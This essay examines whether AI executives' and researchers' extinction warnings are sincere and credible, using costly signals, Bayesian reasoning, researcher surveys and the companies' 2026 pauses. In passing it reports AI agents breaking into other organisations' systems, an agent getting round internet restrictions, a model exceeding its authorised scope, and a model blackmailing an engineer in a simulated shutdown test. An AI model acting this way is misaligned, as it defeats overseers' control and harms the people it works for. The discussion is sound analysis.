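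Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people, predicted an apocalypse within 12 months and replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. If they are right about who was behind the second account, it was presumably meant to make people who worry about AI look dangerous. Of all the allegations the two sides have made against each other, this one comes closest to what most people mean by a psyop.

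## Do the people who warn believe what they say?

What people have given up to issue such warnings, and what they said when they had nothing to sell, are better evidence of their sincerity than how they publicised the warnings.

### What an insincere person would pay

An act can show belief if it would not pay someone who lacked the belief. The economist Michael Spence set out the reasoning in "Job Market Signaling" (1973), using the example of education, which can tell employers who is able if able people find it less costly to acquire. To apply the idea to warnings, let *G* be everything a person gains for himself by warning, such as money, fame or a better job, and let *C* be what the warning costs him. An insincere person warns only if

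*G* > *C*

A sincere person also values making the danger less likely. If that is worth *B* to him, he warns whenever *G* + *B* > *C*. When the cost lies between *G* and *G* + *B*, only the sincere person warns, so the warning is a costly signal of sincerity. Posting an opinion on X usually costs too little to separate the sincere from the insincere.

Daniel Kokotajlo faced a much larger cost when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, even though Alexander says refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. If Kokotajlo thought he had an 80% chance of losing it, his expected cost was $1.6 million. An insincere person would have refused only if he expected to gain more than that from being free to criticise OpenAI. That seems unlikely, because he could have signed, kept the shares and still made a career of warning about AI in general.

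He probably lost little or nothing. After journalists reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel equity that former employees had already earned. His refusal is still good evidence that he believed what he said, because what matters is what he expected to lose when he refused, unless he guessed that OpenAI would back down. The same refusal by someone who left a year later would be weaker evidence, since that person would know OpenAI had backed down.

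A costly signal does not show how strong a belief is. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%, but someone who put it at 5% might have made the same choice.

Coxon's case is less clear. Alexander thinks Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars in equity, but gives no figure. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and technology companies commonly give employees no shares until they have stayed a year, so he may have given up money he expected but did not yet own. That is still a loss, and with a stock-market flotation weeks away, an opportunist would have been tempted to stay. Coxon also gained more than most people who resign, because he became famous overnight. He had little reason to expect this, since Mrinank Sharma's farewell post in February had drawn about a hundredth of the audience. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said he was leaving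 the industry. If he takes a well-paid AI job in two years, the sacrifice will look much smaller.

Geoffrey Hinton gave up very little money by leaving Google. He was 75 and had sold the company his start-up for $44 million ten years before. But he was already one of the most honoured scientists in his field, so he also had little to gain by warning people, and when someone has little to gain, even a small sacrifice is some evidence of sincerity. He mostly sacrificed his pride, by telling the world that his life's work might turn out to be a disaster.

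The employees' letter of July 2026 is weaker evidence of sincerity. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 people signed it, including executives. An employee risks little by signing a list that long, particularly if their own managers are on it.

People can also stake their reputations on a date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. It also quotes Paul Christiano, speaking for himself, not OpenAI, who saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Even most people in AI safety think such risks are more likely to be years away. Kokotajlo will look foolish if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, and a cynic would have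 chosen a later date. Christiano risks less, because there could have been a reasonable chance of a disaster even if none happens.

### Before there was a company to promote

Dario Amodei was discussing the danger years before he had a company. On 27 October 2013 he took part in a conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on the risks of superintelligence. The record runs to 62 pages. Alexander points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then and that Amodei did not work in technology. The conversation shows that Amodei spent his free time on the question when he had no company or product to promote, though it doesn't show that he agreed with Yudkowsky about how likely disaster was.

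In the 2017 interview Alexander quotes about cooperation between laboratories, Amodei said he mainly worked on safety. OpenAI's safety team then consisted of him and Christiano, with a third person due to join a few weeks later.

Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He had invested in DeepMind but did not yet have his own AI laboratory. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting that year to persuade him to soften his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. So at least one technology executive thought at the time that such talk was bad for business. Musk's later conduct is harder to reconcile with his fears. In March 2023 he signed the letter asking laboratories to pause and registered xAI, which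 later built competing models.

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he joked that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He was not yet promoting a laboratory, but he soon would be, as OpenAI began that December.

Emails from the months in between became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. This matches what he said in public. But Musk was rich and known to fear AI, and Altman wanted his money, so Altman had a reason to sound afraid even in private.

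In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent Musk a riskier email on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. It said that the company structure under discussion could give Musk absolute control over a human-level AI, and that OpenAI existed to prevent such a dictatorship. Musk, who was paying many of the bills, replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. An email that could anger a major donor makes little sense as advertising. But Sutskever and Brockman were warning about one man's permanent power, which is a different danger from extinction.

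The New Yorker's April 2026 profile of Altman describes another private discussion from 2017, in a passage that Alexander quotes. Amodei had hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. He recalled that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. This is one man's memory of a meeting nine years earlier. If it is accurate, Amodei's side was arguing for cooperation when no customer or regulator was listening, and Brockman was more interested in the competition.

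These records are good evidence that Amodei was sincere in the 2010s and somewhat weaker evidence that Altman was. They can't show that either man still believes the warnings. In November 2023 Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and an essay he published the following September did not mention extinction. In October 2024 Amodei published about 14,000 words on how well AI could turn out, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer".

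Both men became more cheerful in public as their companies grew and had more to sell. If the companies used fear as advertising, one would expect the opposite. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of downplaying the power of what they were building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Both men sounded much more worried again in 2026. That year's hacking incidents had given them new reasons for worry, but by then the public also expected fear from them. When a leader's tone changes this much, his words are a poor guide to what he believes, and his actions deserve more weight.

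### What other researchers answer

Most AI researchers have no company to promote. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed them four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% answered. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

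Survey respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer to the general version of the question was 18.3%, and the median was 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median had been 5% in 2023, but opinion may have moved less than this doubling implies. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in their journal article on the 2023 survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents already gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

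The question also covers outcomes that people would survive. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Scher overstates the result, because a respondent who fears that machines will permanently take over but leave people alive could also have answered 10%.

Alexander notes that most respondents to the AI Impacts survey were academics with no company affiliation. They would gain nothing from rules that favoured Anthropic or from a rise in its share price. AI Impacts pays respondents about $50 each, whatever they answer. Researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. This makes the survey less representative of the whole field but more useful for learning what outsiders think.

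Academics aren't wholly disinterested either, since alarm about AI can bring grants to people who study its dangers. But few of the survey's respondents specialise in the subject. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which relies mainly on figures from 2023, reports that only 10.3% said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them.

The low response rate is a more serious worry, because people who fear AI may be more likely to answer. According to the FAQ, the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. People who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. These are good answers for 2023, when 15% responded, but the newer survey had a lower response rate, so it could be more biased. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation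 thinks the danger is negligible, roughly 760 people still put the chance at 10% or more.

A survey respondent who has barely thought about superhuman machines and puts the chance of disaster at 5% may only mean that he can't rule it out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question in 2023 and drew attention to the influence of effective altruism. AI Impacts says it tests several wordings because answers depend on them.

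Other answers suggest that many respondents do not hold the belief strongly. Asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace and 34% a slower one, and only 9% wanted it much slower. More respondents were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%). Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

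A newer poll better reflects researchers' views in 2026. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October, a month after Coxon resigned. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The sample is small, and a catastrophe need not threaten humanity's survival.

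Many researchers outside the companies hold some version of this belief, so the companies did not have to invent it to profit from it, whether or not these estimates are right. The surveys do not show that any particular executive shares the belief, and few respondents seem nearly as convinced as Coxon.

### If they believe it, why do they build it?

The best evidence against the leaders' sincerity is that they say their product might kill everyone while their companies spend billions of dollars making it more capable.

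They usually reply, as Altman did in 2015, that somebody will build the technology anyway, so careful people should get there first. Stanciuc describes a trap in which everyone seems to believe in the risk, but no one thinks he can stop alone, because stopping "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

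Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he considers absurdly high. He says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

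Palisade recruited the twelve through its own contacts, and safety teams are over-represented, so they are not typical employees. But they do show that two people can share a fear and make opposite decisions about whether to stay in their jobs. Staying is therefore only weak evidence that someone does not believe the warning.

The reply about careful developers can also be tested with arithmetic. Suppose a reckless company is working alone, and its success would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe. A careful company then joins, with an even chance of finishing first and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. The average risk falls to 15%. But the new competitor may make both companies hurry. If hurrying adds six percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the average becomes 21%, and the careful company has made things worse. A founder who believes the reply has to believe that his company is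 much safer than the others, that it has a good chance of winning, and that it will not speed up the race by much.

Nobody knows the real numbers. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely results of letting AI systems build their successors. He analyses the decision to start as a game because another developer is making the same choice. Given this uncertainty, a founder can sincerely adopt whichever assumptions allow him to continue.

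*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower and estimates the probability of a global catastrophe under different policies. The results depend on how long the takeoff, the stretch of very rapid AI progress, would last at full speed:

| What the developers do | Takeoff of 18 months | Takeoff of 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone and works on safety | 29% | 49% |
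| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure the real danger, but they do show a gap in the companies' reply. A joint pause works best, as the companies say, but in this model a leader that pauses alone still achieves a great deal. It can wait about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Geoffrey Irving, another of Palisade's interviewees, puts the chance of extinction at about half. He also thinks the companies could stop on their own and exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem.

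Amodei could answer that he does not have 12 months, since he estimates that American laboratories are at most a few months apart. But a careful developer wants to be ahead so that it can slow down when slowing down matters. If it never uses any of its lead for safety, the world gains little from its being ahead.

People can also be sincere about their reason for doing something and carry on after that reason no longer applies. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Most of them had presumably meant it when they cited the threat of a German bomb, but by then they had other reasons to finish.

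### A dropped promise and several pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is some of the strongest evidence against its sincerity. The promise earned the company trust from the day it was made, but would have constrained it only later, when its models became dangerous. An insincere company would make such a promise and withdraw it before having to act on it. But the new rule also follows from the argument about careful developers, because a company with no lead cannot pause for long without falling behind. A sincere company could have changed its mind for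 that reason, though it should have seen the problem when it made the promise. A better test of Anthropic's sincerity is whether it slows down when it does have a lead.

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. After an agent got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause nearly all remaining work that let its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

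These pauses lost the companies money and time, but they followed accidents that politicians and regulators were already investigating. A carmaker can recall a model with faulty brakes to avoid lawsuits and more crashes, without believing that cars threaten civilisation. In the terms of the inequality, an AI company in that position gains so much by pausing that an insincere one would pause too.

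OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision before any customer was harmed. But after the summer's events, selling a model with that known fault would also have been a large commercial risk.

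Anthropic's handling of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is just as ambiguous. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic gave four METR researchers access for 11 weeks. In November they concluded that AI development at the company was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their AI research. A company would have reason to keep such details secret whether it feared a race or only wanted to win it.

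A pause would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if no accident had forced it and a competitor stood to benefit. Mynavi News reported alongside Amodei's second essay that in November Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. That may come close to such a pause. If Anthropic had no technical or legal reason to wait, it gave up time that a company interested only in winning would have kept.

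## Does a motive to warn make the warning less credible?

People can believe their own warnings and still profit from them. The profit is a good reason to be careful about taking them at their word. Critics often treat it as a sufficient reply to the warning, but it is a poor reason to reject an argument that anyone can check.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false solely because of its origin. IU Pressbooks' *Arguments X* gives the example of a reader who refuses to believe a Wall Street Journal report that lower taxes help the economy, on the grounds that the newspaper always says what Republicans want. The newspaper may be biased, but its bias doesn't determine whether lower taxes help the economy.

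Philosophers of science similarly separate how someone arrives at an idea from what justifies it. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* discusses this distinction with reference to Hans Reichenbach. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. The dream was no evidence for the ring, which chemists accept because of later experiments.

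David Sacks suggested in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. If he was right, the orchestration affected the publicity but not how dangerous AI is, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the danger because of it. In 1941, C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for a tempting form of this mistake, in which someone assumes that his opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how he came to be so foolish.

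Not every remark about motive is a fallacy, however. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock argues that people who allege bias rarely offer it as proof that a position is false. He describes a Canadian climate researcher who told an audience that people with much to lose from new policies backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock suggested afterwards that such a remark is usually a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully, and the researcher agreed that he had meant it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* adds that when factory owners publish studies showing that their pollution is within the law, the studies may be sound even though they serve the owners' interests.

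Hitchcock treats accusations of hypocrisy the same way. Sacks told CBS News that it made no sense for Dario Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thought frontier AI would end humanity. He wanted Amodei to explain how he would make it safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’ Or Explain How*. Amodei does owe people an explanation, but if he had none, that would reflect on him without being evidence about AI, just as a doctor who smokes can still be right about cigarettes.

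### Taking someone's word

Most of what people know about history, medicine or science comes from testimony they haven't checked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views of when it is reasonable to accept testimony. Reductionists think a listener needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists think a listener may believe what he hears unless he has a reason to doubt it (a "defeater"). On either view, someone who learns that a speaker gains from alarm has a reason to trust him less.

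Evan Hubinger gave no calculation for his estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, so anyone who adopts his number is relying on his judgement and honesty. A Prospect essayist was dismayed that journalists hardly examined where such claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology know best. That complaint is fair when the claim is a bare number, because the reader has nothing to examine except its source.

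### How much to discount

Probability theory gives a rule for how far a warning should change a listener's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of hearing it if it is not)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the listener's odds before he hears the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds he should have afterwards. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

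Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and then hears one of these people warn about it. The numbers are invented:

| Who is warning? | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A salesman who profits from alarm | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| An expert with no stake | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
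| An employee who loses money by warning | 40% | 4% | 10 | 53% |

The salesman would warn whether or not the danger is real, so his warning doesn't change the estimate. The expert is four times as likely to warn if the danger is real as if it is not, so his warning raises the estimate to 31%, though a false alarm is still more likely. The employee usually keeps quiet even if the danger is real, because he has a lot to lose by speaking, but he hardly ever warns if it is not.

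The salesman's warning leaves the estimate unchanged at 10%. A warning is evidence of safety only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger than when there is. The fact that AI's makers profit from fear therefore doesn't justify critics' conclusion that AI must be harmless.

A listener often doesn't know what kind of speaker he is hearing. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what people should do when every available expert may be biased, or when they cannot tell which ones are. The rule still works if the listener can estimate how likely the speaker is to be biased. If he thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the salesman or the expert with no stake, he should expect a warning 85% of the time when the danger is real and 55% of the time when it is not. Hearing a warning then raises his estimate of the danger to about 15%. That increase is only a quarter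 of what he would get from a warning he knew came from the expert.

Amodei is hard to place in the table. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, reports that Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, and asks who benefits when fear drives policy. If alarm raises that valuation, Amodei resembles the salesman, and if alarm lowers it, he resembles the employee. Before the flotation, Asianet Newsable pointed out that slower development could save Anthropic billions in training costs but also give its competitors time to catch up. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so it is too early to say confidently whether his motives make his warning more or less credible.

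### When many people say the same thing

A long list of worried experts is more convincing than one only if the experts are at least partly independent. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a listener knows the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. More generally, a second person's agreement adds evidence only if he is less likely to agree when the first person is wrong than when the first person is right.

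In the example above, one expert with no stake raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 31%. A second expert would raise it to 64% if they had reached the same conclusion independently, but would leave it at 31% if they were only repeating the first.

Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* argues that people should question the independence of the groups that promoted Coxon's thread, because they share a donor. Many of the best-known warners have also read the same books and worked in the same offices, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent witnesses. It is usually still stronger evidence than one warner's word because, as Goldman notes, a person who hears someone else's reasons, looks for objections and finds that the objections fail has done some checking of his own.

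### Believing what pays

Interests can distort an expert's opinion without making him lie. Goldman cites research published in 1999 on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. Some researchers may have honestly read unclear results too generously, and the companies may have mainly funded studies of drugs they expected to succeed.

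The first of these processes is motivated reasoning, which experimenters can produce by giving people a side at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues did this in "Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining" (1995). Their participants read the papers from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers assigned each participant to play the motorcyclist or the driver, and offered a bonus for guessing closely how much the judge would award. When participants knew their roles before reading the papers, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the driver. The gap was only about $7,000 when they learned their roles after reading. The bonus gave participants a reason to guess accurately, so the larger gap suggests that knowing their side changed how they read the evidence.

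People also persuade themselves of positions they have to defend. In "Self-Persuasion" (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to think that the facts supported whichever side they had to argue. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but an hour of hearing the other side did not remove it. The study did not involve AI researchers, but there is little reason to think that expertise protects them. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* finds that experts are susceptible to much the same biases as novices.

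An AI executive who has spent years telling investors that his technology will transform the world might thus come to believe sincerely in its power, including its power to destroy. If he would have reached this belief whether or not it was true, his warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as the salesman's. Proof of sincerity, such as a costly signal, therefore rules out lying but not bias.

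Amodei was interested in the danger in 2013, before Anthropic existed, so the company could not have biased him towards alarm then. Critics who attribute his belief to Anthropic's profits have to explain why the belief came first, though he may have been biased in other ways, for example by friends who shared the worry.

### Who joins an AI company

The same early interest makes Amodei's warning less informative in another way. If worried people seek jobs at AI companies, perhaps to make the technology safer, many employees will be worried even if nothing inside the companies is frightening.

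Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers fear extinction. A company that advertises its concern for safety hires 45 of them, along with 45 of the other 900. Half its staff now fear extinction, compared with a tenth of the field, before any of them has seen the company's secrets. A reporter who discovers this might well think the employees know something the public does not.

A change of mind after joining an AI company is better evidence that someone learned something there. Coxon is a partial example because he was not known at OpenAI for talking about safety, but he may have picked up the fear from the people around him rather than from anything he saw in the models.

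Alexander claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who left or never worked there. If so, neither hiring nor salaries can explain much of the alarm. But his evidence is a list of prominent people and a survey of mostly academics, and he doesn't compare the groups directly.

Selection also works in the opposite direction, because someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is unlikely to take a job selling the chips that train it. The calm of people who take such jobs is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

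### What the unworried have at stake

People who accuse AI companies of profiting from fear often have a financial interest in the public being less afraid. Sacks has extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). The group campaigns against corporate influence on government, so it has reasons to dislike him, but its description of his business is accurate. Companies he has invested in could lose money if governments imposed strict rules.

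Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also invests in AI start-ups, including the French company Mistral, which releases open-weight models and would be hurt by rules that such models cannot meet. Andreessen has called the heads of AI companies bootleggers, but his firm's stake in one of their competitors gives him an interest in the opposite policy.

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which builds AI models and uses AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see. In 2017 he called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible". Swoboda and colleagues note that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later expressed scepticism about speculative predictions and wanted people to focus on current problems. A company that already faces lawsuits and regulators over its existing products has little to gain from a new reason to restrict it.

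Jensen Huang co-founded and heads Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train large models. A slowdown in training would reduce demand for those chips. Huang also disagrees with Amodei about trade, since Amodei has lobbied for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, where Nvidia wants to sell them.

Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops an alternative to large language models. Alexander puts the company's value at $3 billion. LeCun's argument that language models will not reach human-level intelligence is also an argument for investing in his company. He held similar views long before he founded it, though he was working for Meta then.

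The same calculation applies to their reassurances. Suppose an investor in AI would reassure the public 95% of the time if the danger were imaginary and 85% of the time if it were real. A listener who put the chance of real danger at 10% should lower it to about 9% after hearing the investor. If the expert with no stake denied the danger as reliably as she warned of it, her denial would lower his estimate from 10% to about 3%.

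Alexander, who rejects cynical explanations of the warnings, mentions in a parenthesis that LeCun runs an AI company and isn't worried. He clearly hints that LeCun's position may bias him. That is a reason to examine LeCun's arguments more closely, but they may still be right.

An admission against interest should count for more on this side too. Freedom Bunker reports that Sacks said a company that trained a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, would be following "a recipe for Frankenstein". Sacks invests in AI, so it is surprising that he conceded it could get out of control. But he was attacking Anthropic, which he had been criticising for more than a year, so the remark also helped his case against the company.

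Some sceptics have no comparable stake. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a nonprofit research centre, told *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Yoshua Bengio, an academic without a large AI company to promote, thinks the danger is serious. Excluding everyone with money at stake would therefore still leave experts on both sides. Swoboda and colleagues conclude from a similar disagreement between Hinton and LeCun that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

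### An estimate and an experiment

A motive can justify discounting a bare estimate, such as Hubinger's 10% or LeCun's assurance that there is little to fear, because the reader has only the speaker's judgement to go on. But when an argument's premises are stated, a reader can look for a false one without knowing who wrote the argument.

Experiments fall somewhere between the two. Wilcox, who accuses Anthropic of using fear to gain influence, also cites the company's own finding that its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of an extreme simulated shutdown test. He uses the figure as evidence against Anthropic, so he evidently does not think the company's motives make it false.

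Anthropic's interests are still a reason to ask how it designed the test, whether it tried milder scenarios and which results it left out. If it published only the most dramatic of a hundred tests, the figure could be accurate but misleading. Anthropic has released the code for a later set of blackmail experiments, so researchers who doubt the results can change the scenario and run the tests themselves.

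Most people will never do that. Goldman observes that a layperson cannot check much of an expert's argument, so accepting even a published argument takes some trust. He suggests watching how experts answer one another. If one side keeps answering the other's evidence and the other side has no replies, a layperson has some reason to think the first side knows more, though a skilled debater can give the same impression. Replication by someone with the opposite interest would be more reassuring. If researchers at Nvidia repeated Anthropic's tests and got the same result, a wish to frighten people could not explain that result.

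## If the warnings are sincere, where might they be mistaken?

People who warn of extinction in good faith can make four kinds of mistake:

- They are wrong about the mechanism if very capable AI would not escape human control, or would do no great harm if it did.
- They are wrong about the timing if AI could become that dangerous, but only after many decades.
- They are wrong about the probability if a disaster could happen soon but is much less likely than they claim.
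- They are wrong about the remedy if the danger is as large as they think but the measures they want would not reduce it.

A geologist who warns a town about a volcano could make each of these mistakes. The mountain may not be a volcano, it may not erupt for a thousand years, the chance of an eruption this year may be 0.1% rather than 10%, or she may send people to shelter in the valley where the lava will flow. A sceptic who shows that she made one of these mistakes has not shown that she made the other three.

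### What would count against a 10% estimate?

If people are still alive in 2036, that won't show that Evan Hubinger was wrong to put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, because his estimate also implied that they would probably survive. Suppose he had said exactly 10% and another forecaster had said 1%. The probability of survival would be 90% on his estimate and 99% on the other. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible should then raise the probability that the 1% forecast was right only from 50% to 52%.

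Repeated short-term forecasts are easier to test. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will stop people from living normally within a year. His estimate covers death and enslavement but also collateral damage such as a major war. If he repeated it every year for ten years and life went on normally, the probability of that outcome under his estimates would be only 11%, and people could reasonably conclude that he had been too gloomy.

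Listeners can also check a forecaster's predictions about smaller things. If he gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten should happen. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make one of Anthropic's forecasts testable. It defines "powerful AI" precisely enough to check whether it has arrived, describes what the preceding years would have to look like, and estimates a roughly 6% chance that the forecast comes true. It also points out that Anthropic made no intermediate predictions, which would have shown much earlier whether the forecast was on course.

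The reasons behind an estimate can also turn out to be wrong. Hubinger should lower his estimate if progress stalls well short of human ability, or if developers find a way to verify what a model is trying to do that keeps working as models improve. If no such news would change his estimate, it would not be based on evidence.

### Slow adoption and human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenged both the mechanism and the timing of extinction scenarios in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to transform the world over decades and under human control, as electricity and the internet did.

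*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument about timing on three stages, which the legal review site Jotwell illustrates with legal work. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Most of the recent progress in AI has been invention, and the later stages take much longer. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to reorganise production around them. In World Bank slides of the same title, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

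In their argument about control, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. They argue that organisations will try a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a machine that misread its instructions as badly as Bostrom's paper-clip maker would fail early, when it could do little damage. People can also audit AI systems, monitor them and restrict their access, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such supervision to become a growing part of human work.

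*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their account of human work to "superintelligent" AI, because they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Readers who think such a system is possible will therefore find the argument about control much less reassuring.

Slow adoption of AI may not help either if the danger begins inside an AI company. Bengio argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that matching people at AI research could be enough, even if the AI fell short of them at other tasks. Its developer could multiply its research workforce by running hundreds of thousands of copies at once, without waiting for other businesses to adopt the AI.

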